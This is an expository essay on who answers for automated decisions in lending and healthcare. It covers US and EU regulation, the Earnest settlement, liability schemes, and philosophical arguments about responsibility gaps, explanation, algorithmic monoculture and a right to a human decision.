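A borrower who is refused a loan rarely has a claim against the loan officer. Under US law on credit discrimination and adverse action notices, the lender is responsible whether an employee or a program refused the loan. Banking supervisors concentrate instead on the danger that a bad model poses to the bank.

For 15 years the main US guidance on banks' models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. The agencies asked banks to keep a list of their models, test them before and during use, and open them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent of the developers and with enough influence to get the model changed.

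In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the advice to name the people responsible for building, testing and monitoring each model. A bank that buys a model still has to understand and monitor it, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. But the guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

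The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly, although the agencies expect banks to set suitable controls for them. It covers other machine-learning models, including most credit scores. In its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI.

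The definition of a model also excludes simple fixed rules, so this guidance probably would not have covered Bank of America's filter. Supervisors would still have had to rely on other law, as they did. The text also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly refuses a thousand good borrowers may count as little risk under this definition, because the bank loses only some profit it didn't know it could have made.

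Since 2016, UK banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each major area of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager as well as the bank, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Large banks that use their own models to calculate capital must also make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

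Regulators have applied the regime to a technology failure at least once. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. The platform was not AI, but banks that rely on suppliers' assurances about AI models run a similar risk.

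Holding a named manager responsible suits automated decisions because the manager doesn't need to have seen the case. It also gives someone with a budget a personal reason to fix the system. It does little to compensate the customer, since a fine on a manager doesn't go to the customer.

### What Earnest had to change

A lender can answer for a model's decisions even if nobody blames a particular employee. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over allegations about several parts of its automated underwriting. The allegations never went to trial.

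Earnest scored applicants partly on their college's "cohort default rate", the share of its former students who default on their loans. An applicant could lose points because of how other people from the same college had repaid. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Under a separate rule, Earnest automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card. The state also accused Earnest of failing to test its models for unfair effects, training them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff, and giving some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

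A college's default rate may well help to predict repayment, so a model that used it could pass every accuracy test a bank supervisor would suggest. The attorney general was asking whether the model treated applicants lawfully, which a lender can't determine by checking only predictive accuracy.

The settlement focused on fixing the system, requiring Earnest to write rules for its use of AI, keep an inventory of its models, test them for discrimination and report to the state. States may bring more of these cases than federal regulators, because the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to claims based on a policy's unequal effects.

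### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, assigns separate duties to developers, which it calls providers, and to deployers. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. In finance and healthcare these include software that:

- assesses a person's creditworthiness or produces a credit score;
- assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance;
- sorts emergency patients by urgency;
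- forms part of a medical device, or is one, if the device needs an outside body's approval.

The rule on credit explicitly exempts fraud detection, so a system that freezes accounts over suspected fraud isn't high-risk under that rule. The insurance entry covers pricing, but doesn't clearly cover software that a private insurer uses to refuse to pay for a treatment.

The developer has to manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, build in automatic logging and write instructions for use. The deployer has to follow those instructions, monitor the results, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. A bank that puts its own name on a supplier's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, also takes on the developer's duties. This makes it harder for a bank and its supplier to blame each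 other, as the Austrian energy company and its credit bureau did.

The developer must also design the system for human oversight, so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These duties are better than merely requiring a signature, but they don't require the deployer to show how many errors its reviewers catch.

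A credit-scoring system counts as high-risk whether it advises a loan officer or decides by itself. Lenders therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by adding a person at the end of the process, as they might hope to do under the GDPR.

These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers have postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to wait for technical standards. It also means that if a borrower is refused next year, the developer may not have had to keep the records that would explain the decision. The Act mostly relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't create a right to compensation.

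### Compensation for defective software

A separate EU directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim against a developer.

The patient still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Developers also remain responsible for updates they control, so they can't escape liability by arguing that the fault arose after the sale.

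But a wrong output doesn't prove a defect. The FDA authorised the diabetic eye system knowing that it would miss some cases. A patient whose disease it misses would have to show something more, such as a poor update or a failure rate well above what the developer stated. The manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

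The directive covers death, injury, some damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or discrimination by itself, so a borrower wrongly refused a loan can't claim compensation under it. The European Commission proposed another law to make negligence claims over AI easier, including claims against deployers, but abandoned it in 2025. Borrowers have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

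### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

These laws can make somebody pay, but it is harder to decide whether anybody deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody does. We normally blame people only for what they could control, which means they could know roughly what would happen and could prevent it. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its makers didn't write and may not be able to predict, and its operator can't predict them either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame for a harm.

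His argument applies best to machines that keep learning while in use. A lender usually leaves its model unchanged between updates and can test it before using it. The lender can often estimate how many applicants the model will misjudge, though nobody can predict which ones. If a lender knows that a model will be wrong in about 500 of its next 10,000 decisions and uses it anyway, the lender has chosen to accept those errors. We can judge that choice as we would judge a hospital manager's decision about how many nurses to put on a night shift, without knowing which patient will suffer if there are too few.

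This reply only partly closes the gap. A deployer might test a model thoroughly, monitor it well, and still harm someone through a failure that no reasonable test would have found. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case, as when a properly tested drug has a rare side effect. But compensation doesn't have to depend on blame. Since the 1980s, the US has paid people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, using a fund supported by a small tax on each dose.

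The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

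One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the plane. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them in an emergency. She argues that public accounts gave too much weight to the pilots' mistakes compared with the system that had made those mistakes more likely.

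A physician who supervises hundreds of AI renewals could end up in the same position. Whether blame would be fair depends on whether the physician had the information, time and authority to catch the error. A physician who lacked all three would be a crumple zone, taking the blame for an error they could not have caught. But some reviewers share the fault. A company doctor who signs thousands of refusals without opening a file knows nobody has checked them, and could at least refuse to sign or report the practice. The manager who set the quota is more to blame, because the manager could have changed it.

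### Accepting liability in advance

When it is unclear who would be responsible for a failure, someone can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots in 2015. Before a robot was used, a sufficiently senior person would agree to answer for whatever it did, even though that person couldn't predict what it would do. Nobody would have to accept the role, but the robot would stay switched off unless someone volunteered.

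The idea applies to banks and clinics more easily than to war, because deployers choose the system, profit from it and can buy insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the diabetic eye system, has said that it accepts medical liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. A primary care doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph has good reason to want that promise before using the product.

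Accepting liability also makes a company compare the cost of injuries with what it charges. Suppose one automated renewal in 100,000 causes an injury that costs $500,000. The expected cost is $5 per renewal, more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. If the rate is one in a million, the expected cost is 50 cents. An insurer would want to know which rate is closer to the true one, and might demand better access to medical records before it offered cover. If patients bear the loss, the company has much less reason to find out the injury rate.

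A small company that promises to pay for its model's errors can go bankrupt, and a company that accepts liability in its advertising can limit it in its contract. If settling a few claims costs less than rebuilding the model, a company may also pay the claims instead of fixing the problem. The patient would then be compensated, but perhaps without an explanation, and the next patient would face the same risk.

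The approach is weakest where many people each lose a little. If a faulty update wrongly refuses 1,500 borrowers, and each pays $300 more for a loan elsewhere, together they lose $450,000. Hardly any will sue over $300, and most will never learn of the fault. A lender could therefore promise to compensate them all at almost no cost, unless it also had to search its records for the people it had harmed and pay them without waiting for a claim.

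## Ethical arguments for and against delegating decisions

Even if a bank pays for all its model's mistakes and names a manager who answers for them, letting the model decide may still be wrong, and so may refusing to let it. Two cases help test the arguments on each side.

A woman applies online for a $10,000 loan. The lender's model estimates a 12% probability that she will default, and the software rejects her application because the lender's limit is 10%. A 70-year-old man with advanced lung cancer has to choose between two treatments. With chemotherapy he would probably live 12 months and be very ill for four of them. With treatment only for his symptoms, he would probably live nine months in reasonable comfort. A model could rank the two options for him, or even place the order for the one it ranked higher.

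### The duty not to keep a worse decision-maker

The main argument for delegation has two premises and a demanding conclusion:

1. An organisation that makes decisions about people should not expose them to more harm than it has to.
2. For some kinds of decision, a model makes fewer harmful errors than the staff who now decide, at no greater cost.
3. Therefore, the organisation should hand those decisions to the model.

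If the argument is right, keeping a human decision-maker needs a defence too. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which used a very effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city went back to human judgement under community pressure, although its success rate was far lower.

One objection to replacing doctors with software is that it changes which patients are harmed, as well as how many. Suppose that in 100,000 scans, doctors miss 200 cancers and software misses 150. The software finds 90 that the doctors would have missed, but misses 40 that they would have found. Each of those 40 patients can object that a doctor would have found her cancer. But if the hospital keeps its doctors, 90 patients can object that the software would have found theirs. Before the scan, no patient knows which group she will be in, so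 every patient has reason to prefer the lower risk.

That reply fails if the software's misses fall mainly on people the hospital can identify, such as women with dense breasts, because their risk would rise so that other people's could fall. The second premise therefore has to hold for each such group. Where it doesn't, the hospital can leave that group's scans to doctors.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) challenge the comparison itself, arguing that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. This is a serious problem in the cancer case, because researchers can check a survival prediction against what happened, but no record shows which treatment was right for this man. The argument that AI should decide because it makes fewer errors is therefore weaker here than in cases where people agree on what counts as an error.

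### People who would otherwise go without

If a professional has to make every decision, some people will get theirs too late or never. For them, a fairly good decision by software is better than none, and serving them this way need not take anything from anyone else. So a clinic may delegate even to software that is less accurate than a good doctor.

Suppose specialists detect 95% of the cases of diabetic eye disease they examine, but can see only 40% of the patients who need an examination. They would find 38 of every 100 people with the disease. Software that detects 87% of cases and examines everyone would find 87.

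Critics can reply that the shortage of specialists is a political choice. If software makes the shortage bearable, governments have less reason to end it, and poorer patients may be left with machines while richer ones see doctors. But withholding the software doesn't train any specialists, and patients would lose their sight while the shortage put pressure on governments. The criticism is stronger against a hospital that buys the software and then cuts specialist posts. Its patients lose specialist care they already had, so the hospital would have to show that the software makes fewer harmful errors than the specialists it replaces.

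The argument is weaker for lending, because a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan.

### Like cases, different answers

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same "noise". They describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced identical cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700.

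One argument for delegation is that people in the same position are owed the same treatment. Human judgements of the same case vary, while a fixed model's do not, so delegation removes an unfairness. This argument applies more to a credit score than to a language model, whose answers to the same question can vary.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Averaged over many judgements, the squared error is

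bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around it. Suppose loan officers overestimate the default risk of applicants with short credit histories by 2 percentage points on average, with a noise of 5 points. Their squared error is 4 + 25 = 29. A model with no noise that overestimates the risk by 4 points has a squared error of 16, so it is more accurate although its bias is twice as large.

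The formula treats bias and scattered mistakes as interchangeable, but applicants have reason not to. An applicant who happens to get a harsh officer can try another, whereas a biased model makes the same mistake about her each time. Defenders of the model can answer that a constant bias is easier to find and correct than scattered mistakes.

Lenders can also reduce noise without a model. Averaging the independent estimates of four officers would halve the noise to 2.5 points and cut the squared error to 10.25, though at four times the labour cost. A written rule is cheaper. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm on paper, advisory instead of binding. According to Huq, differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

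### Finding and correcting discrimination

An auditor can test a model for discrimination by running it on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which is impossible to do with a loan officer's past decisions. If such tests make discrimination easier to stop, so does delegating the decision to a model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that the test is even simpler when many firms use one algorithm, because each outcome depends directly on a single ranking.

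But companies often keep their models secret, so the tests may never happen. UnitedHealth, for example, does not have to disclose the source code of nH Predict. A legislature can require companies to let auditors examine a model, though, while no law can reliably reveal an employee's motives.

Auditors also have to decide what to measure. Suppose a score sorts applicants into a high-risk class, in which 50% default, and a low-risk class, in which 5% do. These rates are the same in groups A and B, which have 1,000 applicants each, but 400 people in group A are high-risk and only 100 in group B are. If the lender refuses all high-risk applicants, the results are as follows:

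| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 770 | 905 |
| Would repay but are refused | 200 | 50 |
| Share of good payers refused | 26% | 6% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups, yet good payers in group A are more than four times as likely to be refused. When groups have different default rates, an imperfect score generally can't be equally reliable for both and also have equal error rates, so someone has to choose which matters more. Loan officers would face the same conflict, as Huq points out, so returning the decisions to them would only make that choice harder to see.

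### The claim to be judged as an individual

A woman refused a loan because of a model's prediction could object that she is entitled to be judged on her own conduct, and that the prediction was based on the repayment records of strangers who resemble her on paper. If she is right, the refusal wrongs her even if the prediction was accurate. This objection has force against the lender Earnest, which assessed applicants partly by the loan default rates at their colleges.

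Any prediction about one person draws on what happened to others. A loan officer who refuses someone for missing three payments relies on how other people with missed payments behaved. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has suggested that treating people as individuals means using all relevant information that is reasonably available. By that standard, a model with 200 facts about an applicant may do better than an officer with six, and a rule that refuses everyone under 21 does worse than either.

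The objection to judging people by statistical patterns is stronger when the decision is an accusation. Suppose a bank closes a customer's account for fraud because 90% of accounts with the same pattern of payments are fraudulent. The honest 10% have that pattern too, so the bank would have the same evidence against her even if she were innocent. A record showing that she personally set up a false account is different, because it probably wouldn't exist if she were innocent. Punishing people on the pattern alone also means they gain less by being honest. A bank can therefore fairly use the pattern to decide which payments to check, but the pattern is a poor reason to treat a customer as a criminal.

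### Is there a moral right to a human decision?

Some people would object to letting even an accurate model that used the right evidence decide. They hold that a decision with serious effects on someone's life should come from a person who can listen to her and be moved by what she says. Software can't listen in this sense, so on this view she has a right to have a person decide.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the duty to base decisions on reasons and individual facts, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. Human review can increase the number of errors, as earlier evidence on reviewers also showed. Being judged by a person also isn't always dignified, and a benefits claimant may prefer an impersonal form to explaining her debts to a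 hurried stranger.

Better-off people may also use a right to human review more often. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. If 60 people with correct decisions and 20 with wrong ones appealed, and the reviewer granted half of the appeals in each group, the reviewer would correct 10 errors and create 30.

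Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy, equality and due process. This would help many people at once, but a model can be well calibrated across many cases and still misjudge one person. If 1,000 applicants have a predicted default risk of 10% and 100 of them default, the model is well calibrated. One of the 1,000 may still have that score only because the credit bureau put a stranger's debt in her file. Improving the data for future applicants doesn't help her get a loan now. She needs a way to correct her own file, although that might not require a human decision.

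Huq also limits his argument to decisions by the state, so it applies to a private lender only by analogy. And he would not use machines for ethical or morally charged judgements, which would exclude much of the cancer patient's choice.

A person can also respond to suffering in a way that software may only imitate. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that holistic care requires "a person who cares". They describe a discharge algorithm that might send home a patient who can't walk on level ground, without knowing that she lives up several flights of stairs. A better system could solve this practical problem by asking about the stairs, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a frightened patient should have another person take responsibility for her. This is a reason to have a clinician with the patient, though that clinician doesn't have to interpret her scans.

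### Reasons a person can act on

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what people need in order to look after their own interests. Her argument in *The Right to Explanation* runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within powerful institutions they can't avoid. This includes influencing the rules, planning to meet them, and challenging mistakes.
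2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
4. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from those institutions.

One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because of Behm's bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they need to know why an employer thinks a factor is relevant before they can argue that it isn't.

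One objection is that a detailed explanation may be impossible for an ordinary person to follow, a short one may be useless, and writing one for each person's needs would be expensive. Vredenburgh replies that institutions can describe the general rules and that people can get free help from experts to use them. She gives the example of an Australian system for finding welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and lawfully claimed benefits for the rest of the year would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake without inspecting the code.

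Other philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that there is no such right in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

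Outcomes are a good test when someone can observe them, but a lender who refuses a loan can seldom find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The applicant therefore has a stronger claim to reasons than Taylor's alternative suggests. She could also act on those reasons, for example by paying off a credit card before she applies again.

### Whose values rank the treatments?

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objects to systems that rank treatments by a fixed goal, such as longest survival. The best treatment depends partly on what the patient values. Ranking treatments means weighing different outcomes, and the patient is entitled to set those weights, so a ranking based on someone else's weights intrudes on the patient's decision. McDougall calls this danger "computer knows best", after the old medical attitude that the doctor knows best.

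The cancer patient's choice shows how much the weights matter. If he values a very ill month at a fraction w of a comfortable month, chemotherapy is worth 8 + 4w comfortable months, compared with 9 for treating his symptoms. Chemotherapy is better for him only if w is above 0.25. A model that maximises survival sets w at 1, so it always ranks chemotherapy first.

The best reply is that the model could describe the bad months, prompt the patient to say how he feels about them and show when the ranking changes. McDougall herself wants systems that adapt to patients' values. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, adds that refusing to rank treatments can also undermine a patient's autonomy. A frightened patient with five unranked treatments faces ten pairwise comparisons and may give up. Gerdes would let the patient and doctor rearrange a ranked list according to the patient's values.

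Asking a patient what he wants doesn't solve everything, because few people know their own wishes. His answer may change with the wording of the question, how he slept or whether his daughter is in the room. A doctor who knows him may notice that he is agreeing to chemotherapy only to please his family. But doctors also steer patients towards their own preferences, and *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors often neglect shared decisions because of limited time or training. A model that asks about the patient's values may follow them more closely than a doctor who doesn't ask, provided the patient can reject its ranking.

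### When every lender uses the same model

A refusal by one lender does limited harm if another may approve the loan. If all lenders use the same model, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture, every lender will refuse an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects. Being shut out of credit altogether is much worse than a single refusal, so a shared model may be objectionable even if it is more accurate than the models or staff it replaced.

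Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants, and their errors are unrelated. About 3 in 10,000 good applicants (0.2⁵) will find no lender. If all five switch to one model that wrongly refuses only 10%, that number rises to 1,000 in 10,000, about 300 times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing a model can also harm the firms that use it. In their model, two employers take turns hiring from the same candidates. The second employer gets the runner-up if both use the same ranking, but benefits from an independent opinion if it ranks the candidates itself. They proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose a more accurate shared algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both relied on their own staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic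 Monoculture* (2026) shows that when firms choose freely among sources of advice, the total value of their choices is at least half the best achievable.

In reply to the worry about exclusion, Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting nothing whether the firms share a ranking or not. They accept that fixed thresholds are different, because more people then pass at least one firm's threshold when firms judge independently. They argue that lending is like hiring because lenders have a fixed amount to lend.

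That comparison seems too favorable to shared models. An online lender with a 10% threshold doesn't normally raise it to use up a fixed budget. It can lend less, or borrow more money if many applicants qualify. Competition may move thresholds over time, but the woman who needs $10,000 now faces the current ones. Medicine, which Hedden and Raghavan leave to future work, often has no fixed number of places either. If every hospital reads scans with the same software, and doctors defer to it, a second opinion may add nothing.

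The calculation above exaggerates the change, because lenders' errors were never independent. Lenders read the same credit files, and many have long used the same scores. The best evidence on actual exclusion comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that 10% of people who had made four applications got no recommendation for any of them. But few people had applied to different employers that used the same model, so sharing a model had only a limited effect.

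Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not make their decisions independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If ten firms used unrelated rankings, about 6% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 75% if all ten shared one ranking. When firms used different language models from the same company, somewhat more applicants got no interview than when firms picked models at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of all using the same model.

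A model's mistakes are also harder to discover when every lender uses it. Upstart learned about applicants it had lost by looking at loans they took elsewhere. If every lender had used Upstart's model, many of those loans would not have been made. Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a finding that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so lenders could each use a different one. They could also approve some borderline applicants at random. Either remedy would give people near the threshold another chance and produce the missing data.

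### Which objections are about machines?

One way to test whether an objection depends on the decision-maker being a machine is to ask whether it would also apply to an official who has 90 seconds per file, or to a clerk who must apply a published points table without exceptions.

| Objection | The rushed official | The rigid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judges people as members of a class | Applies, through stereotypes | Applies |
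| Doesn't listen | Mostly applies | Applies |
| Gives no usable reasons | Often applies | Doesn't apply if the rule is public and clear |
| Imposes its own values on patients | Applies | Applies |
| Repeats one error everywhere | Applies less, because officials differ | Applies if every institution adopts the rule |

Most of the objections therefore concern bad institutions. Vredenburgh says her own argument does, and she applies it equally to opaque bureaucracies. A lender can't answer these objections just by moving the decision from software to a loan officer who has the same data and no time to consider it.

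Machines make two of the problems worse. A complex model can be harder to explain than any points table, and a single update can spread an error to every branch overnight. A human official can also refuse to apply a rule when the result would be cruel. Developers can program software to pass such cases to a person, but they have to anticipate what will make a case unusual or rely on the model to detect it.

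Only the demand for a person who cares is clearly an objection to machines as such. It is also the hardest objection to use as a general rule, because the rushed official doesn't meet that demand either. It is most convincing for decisions like the cancer patient's, where the conversation is part of the care, and least convincing for decisions about a card payment.

### What patients and borrowers prefer

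Surveys usually find that people are uneasy about AI decisions. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, about two-thirds were uncomfortable with banks using AI to decide whether they qualified for a loan.

People seem more flexible when they have to choose. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson and colleagues asked nearly 2,500 US adults to choose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis. About 53% chose the doctor and 47% the clinic. More people chose the clinic if their own physician explained that it was more accurate, or if they learned that its trained counsellors would listen to their perspective. This suggests that some people who ask for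 a human decision mainly want a person to listen to them.

Surgical patients appear to want AI in a supporting role. In a study included in Giorgetti and colleagues' review, Ben Hmido and colleagues asked people who had had bowel surgery about software that makes predictions during an operation. The patients saw the software as an adviser, trusted surgeons to make the final decision, and wanted surgeons to be free to depart from its recommendations.

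How people react to a decision on an application, such as one for a loan, also depends on the result. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin, Lim and colleagues found that people felt better about a company if a person had accepted them than if an algorithm had. When the company turned them down, it made much less difference who had decided. This doesn't undermine the rule lawmakers often want, that people should handle refusals, because its purpose is to catch wrongful refusals, not to make applicants feel better.

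These results may soon be out of date, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences for human decisions may weaken over time. Most surveys also leave out what people would have to give up to have a human decide. Someone who prefers a doctor in principle may still choose an AI diagnosis today over an appointment in six weeks.

### Four ways to divide the decisions

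Several compromises try to keep the benefits of delegation while meeting the strongest objections. They give different answers in the two cases.

| Position | The loan refusal | The cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Let the affected person choose who decides | She may ask for a loan officer | He decides how far to rely on the model |
| Delegate only favourable decisions | A person must decide | No clear answer |
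| Delegate by stakes and reversibility | Software may decide if she can quickly challenge it | A person should decide |
| Require proof of better outcomes first | The lender must test its refusals | A trial can test survival, but can't set his values |

Letting people choose whether a human or software makes the decision suits patients best, because a patient bears most of the consequences himself. A borrower's choice also affects the lender, which loses money if she defaults, and other customers, who may pay higher rates. She can reasonably ask for a human reviewer, but not for one who will ignore the risk. Both options also have to be practical. An applicant with an urgent bill has no real choice if the software answers in a minute and the loan officer takes three weeks.

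A rule that software may only make favourable decisions protects a borrower from automatic refusal, but it assumes that one answer is good for the person affected. That assumption fails for a cancer patient when the options are chemotherapy or something gentler. If the rule counted treatment as favourable, software could order chemotherapy without a doctor, but a person would have to approve the gentler option. The rule works for decisions about permission or payment, as in insurance, but not where doing more can also cause harm.

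Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility seems to fit both cases. The lender can reconsider the woman's application next week, but nobody can give the man back four months. But this position conflicts with the argument from fewer errors. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors in 4%, reserving the gravest decisions for doctors doubles the error rate where errors do the most harm. High stakes are a better reason to require stronger evidence before delegating than to rule out delegation forever. Reversibility also depends on circumstances, because a loan refusal two days before the deadline on a house purchase may be final in practice.

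Demanding proof also has a drawback. In the scan example, the software would prevent 50 missed cancers in every 100,000 scans, and patients go without that benefit while the hospital waits for results. A randomised trial reduces this loss because half of the patients get the software straight away, and it protects everyone else if the software is worse than expected. In the borrower's case, proof would require approving a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be refused, and agreeing on whether success means profit for the lender or a loan the borrower can afford.

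A fair trial of an AI system would also measure the people who now make these decisions, because they have rarely had to meet this standard. Few banks have tested whether their loan officers refuse the right people, and few hospitals know how often their doctors recommend treatments that patients would have rejected if they had understood them.
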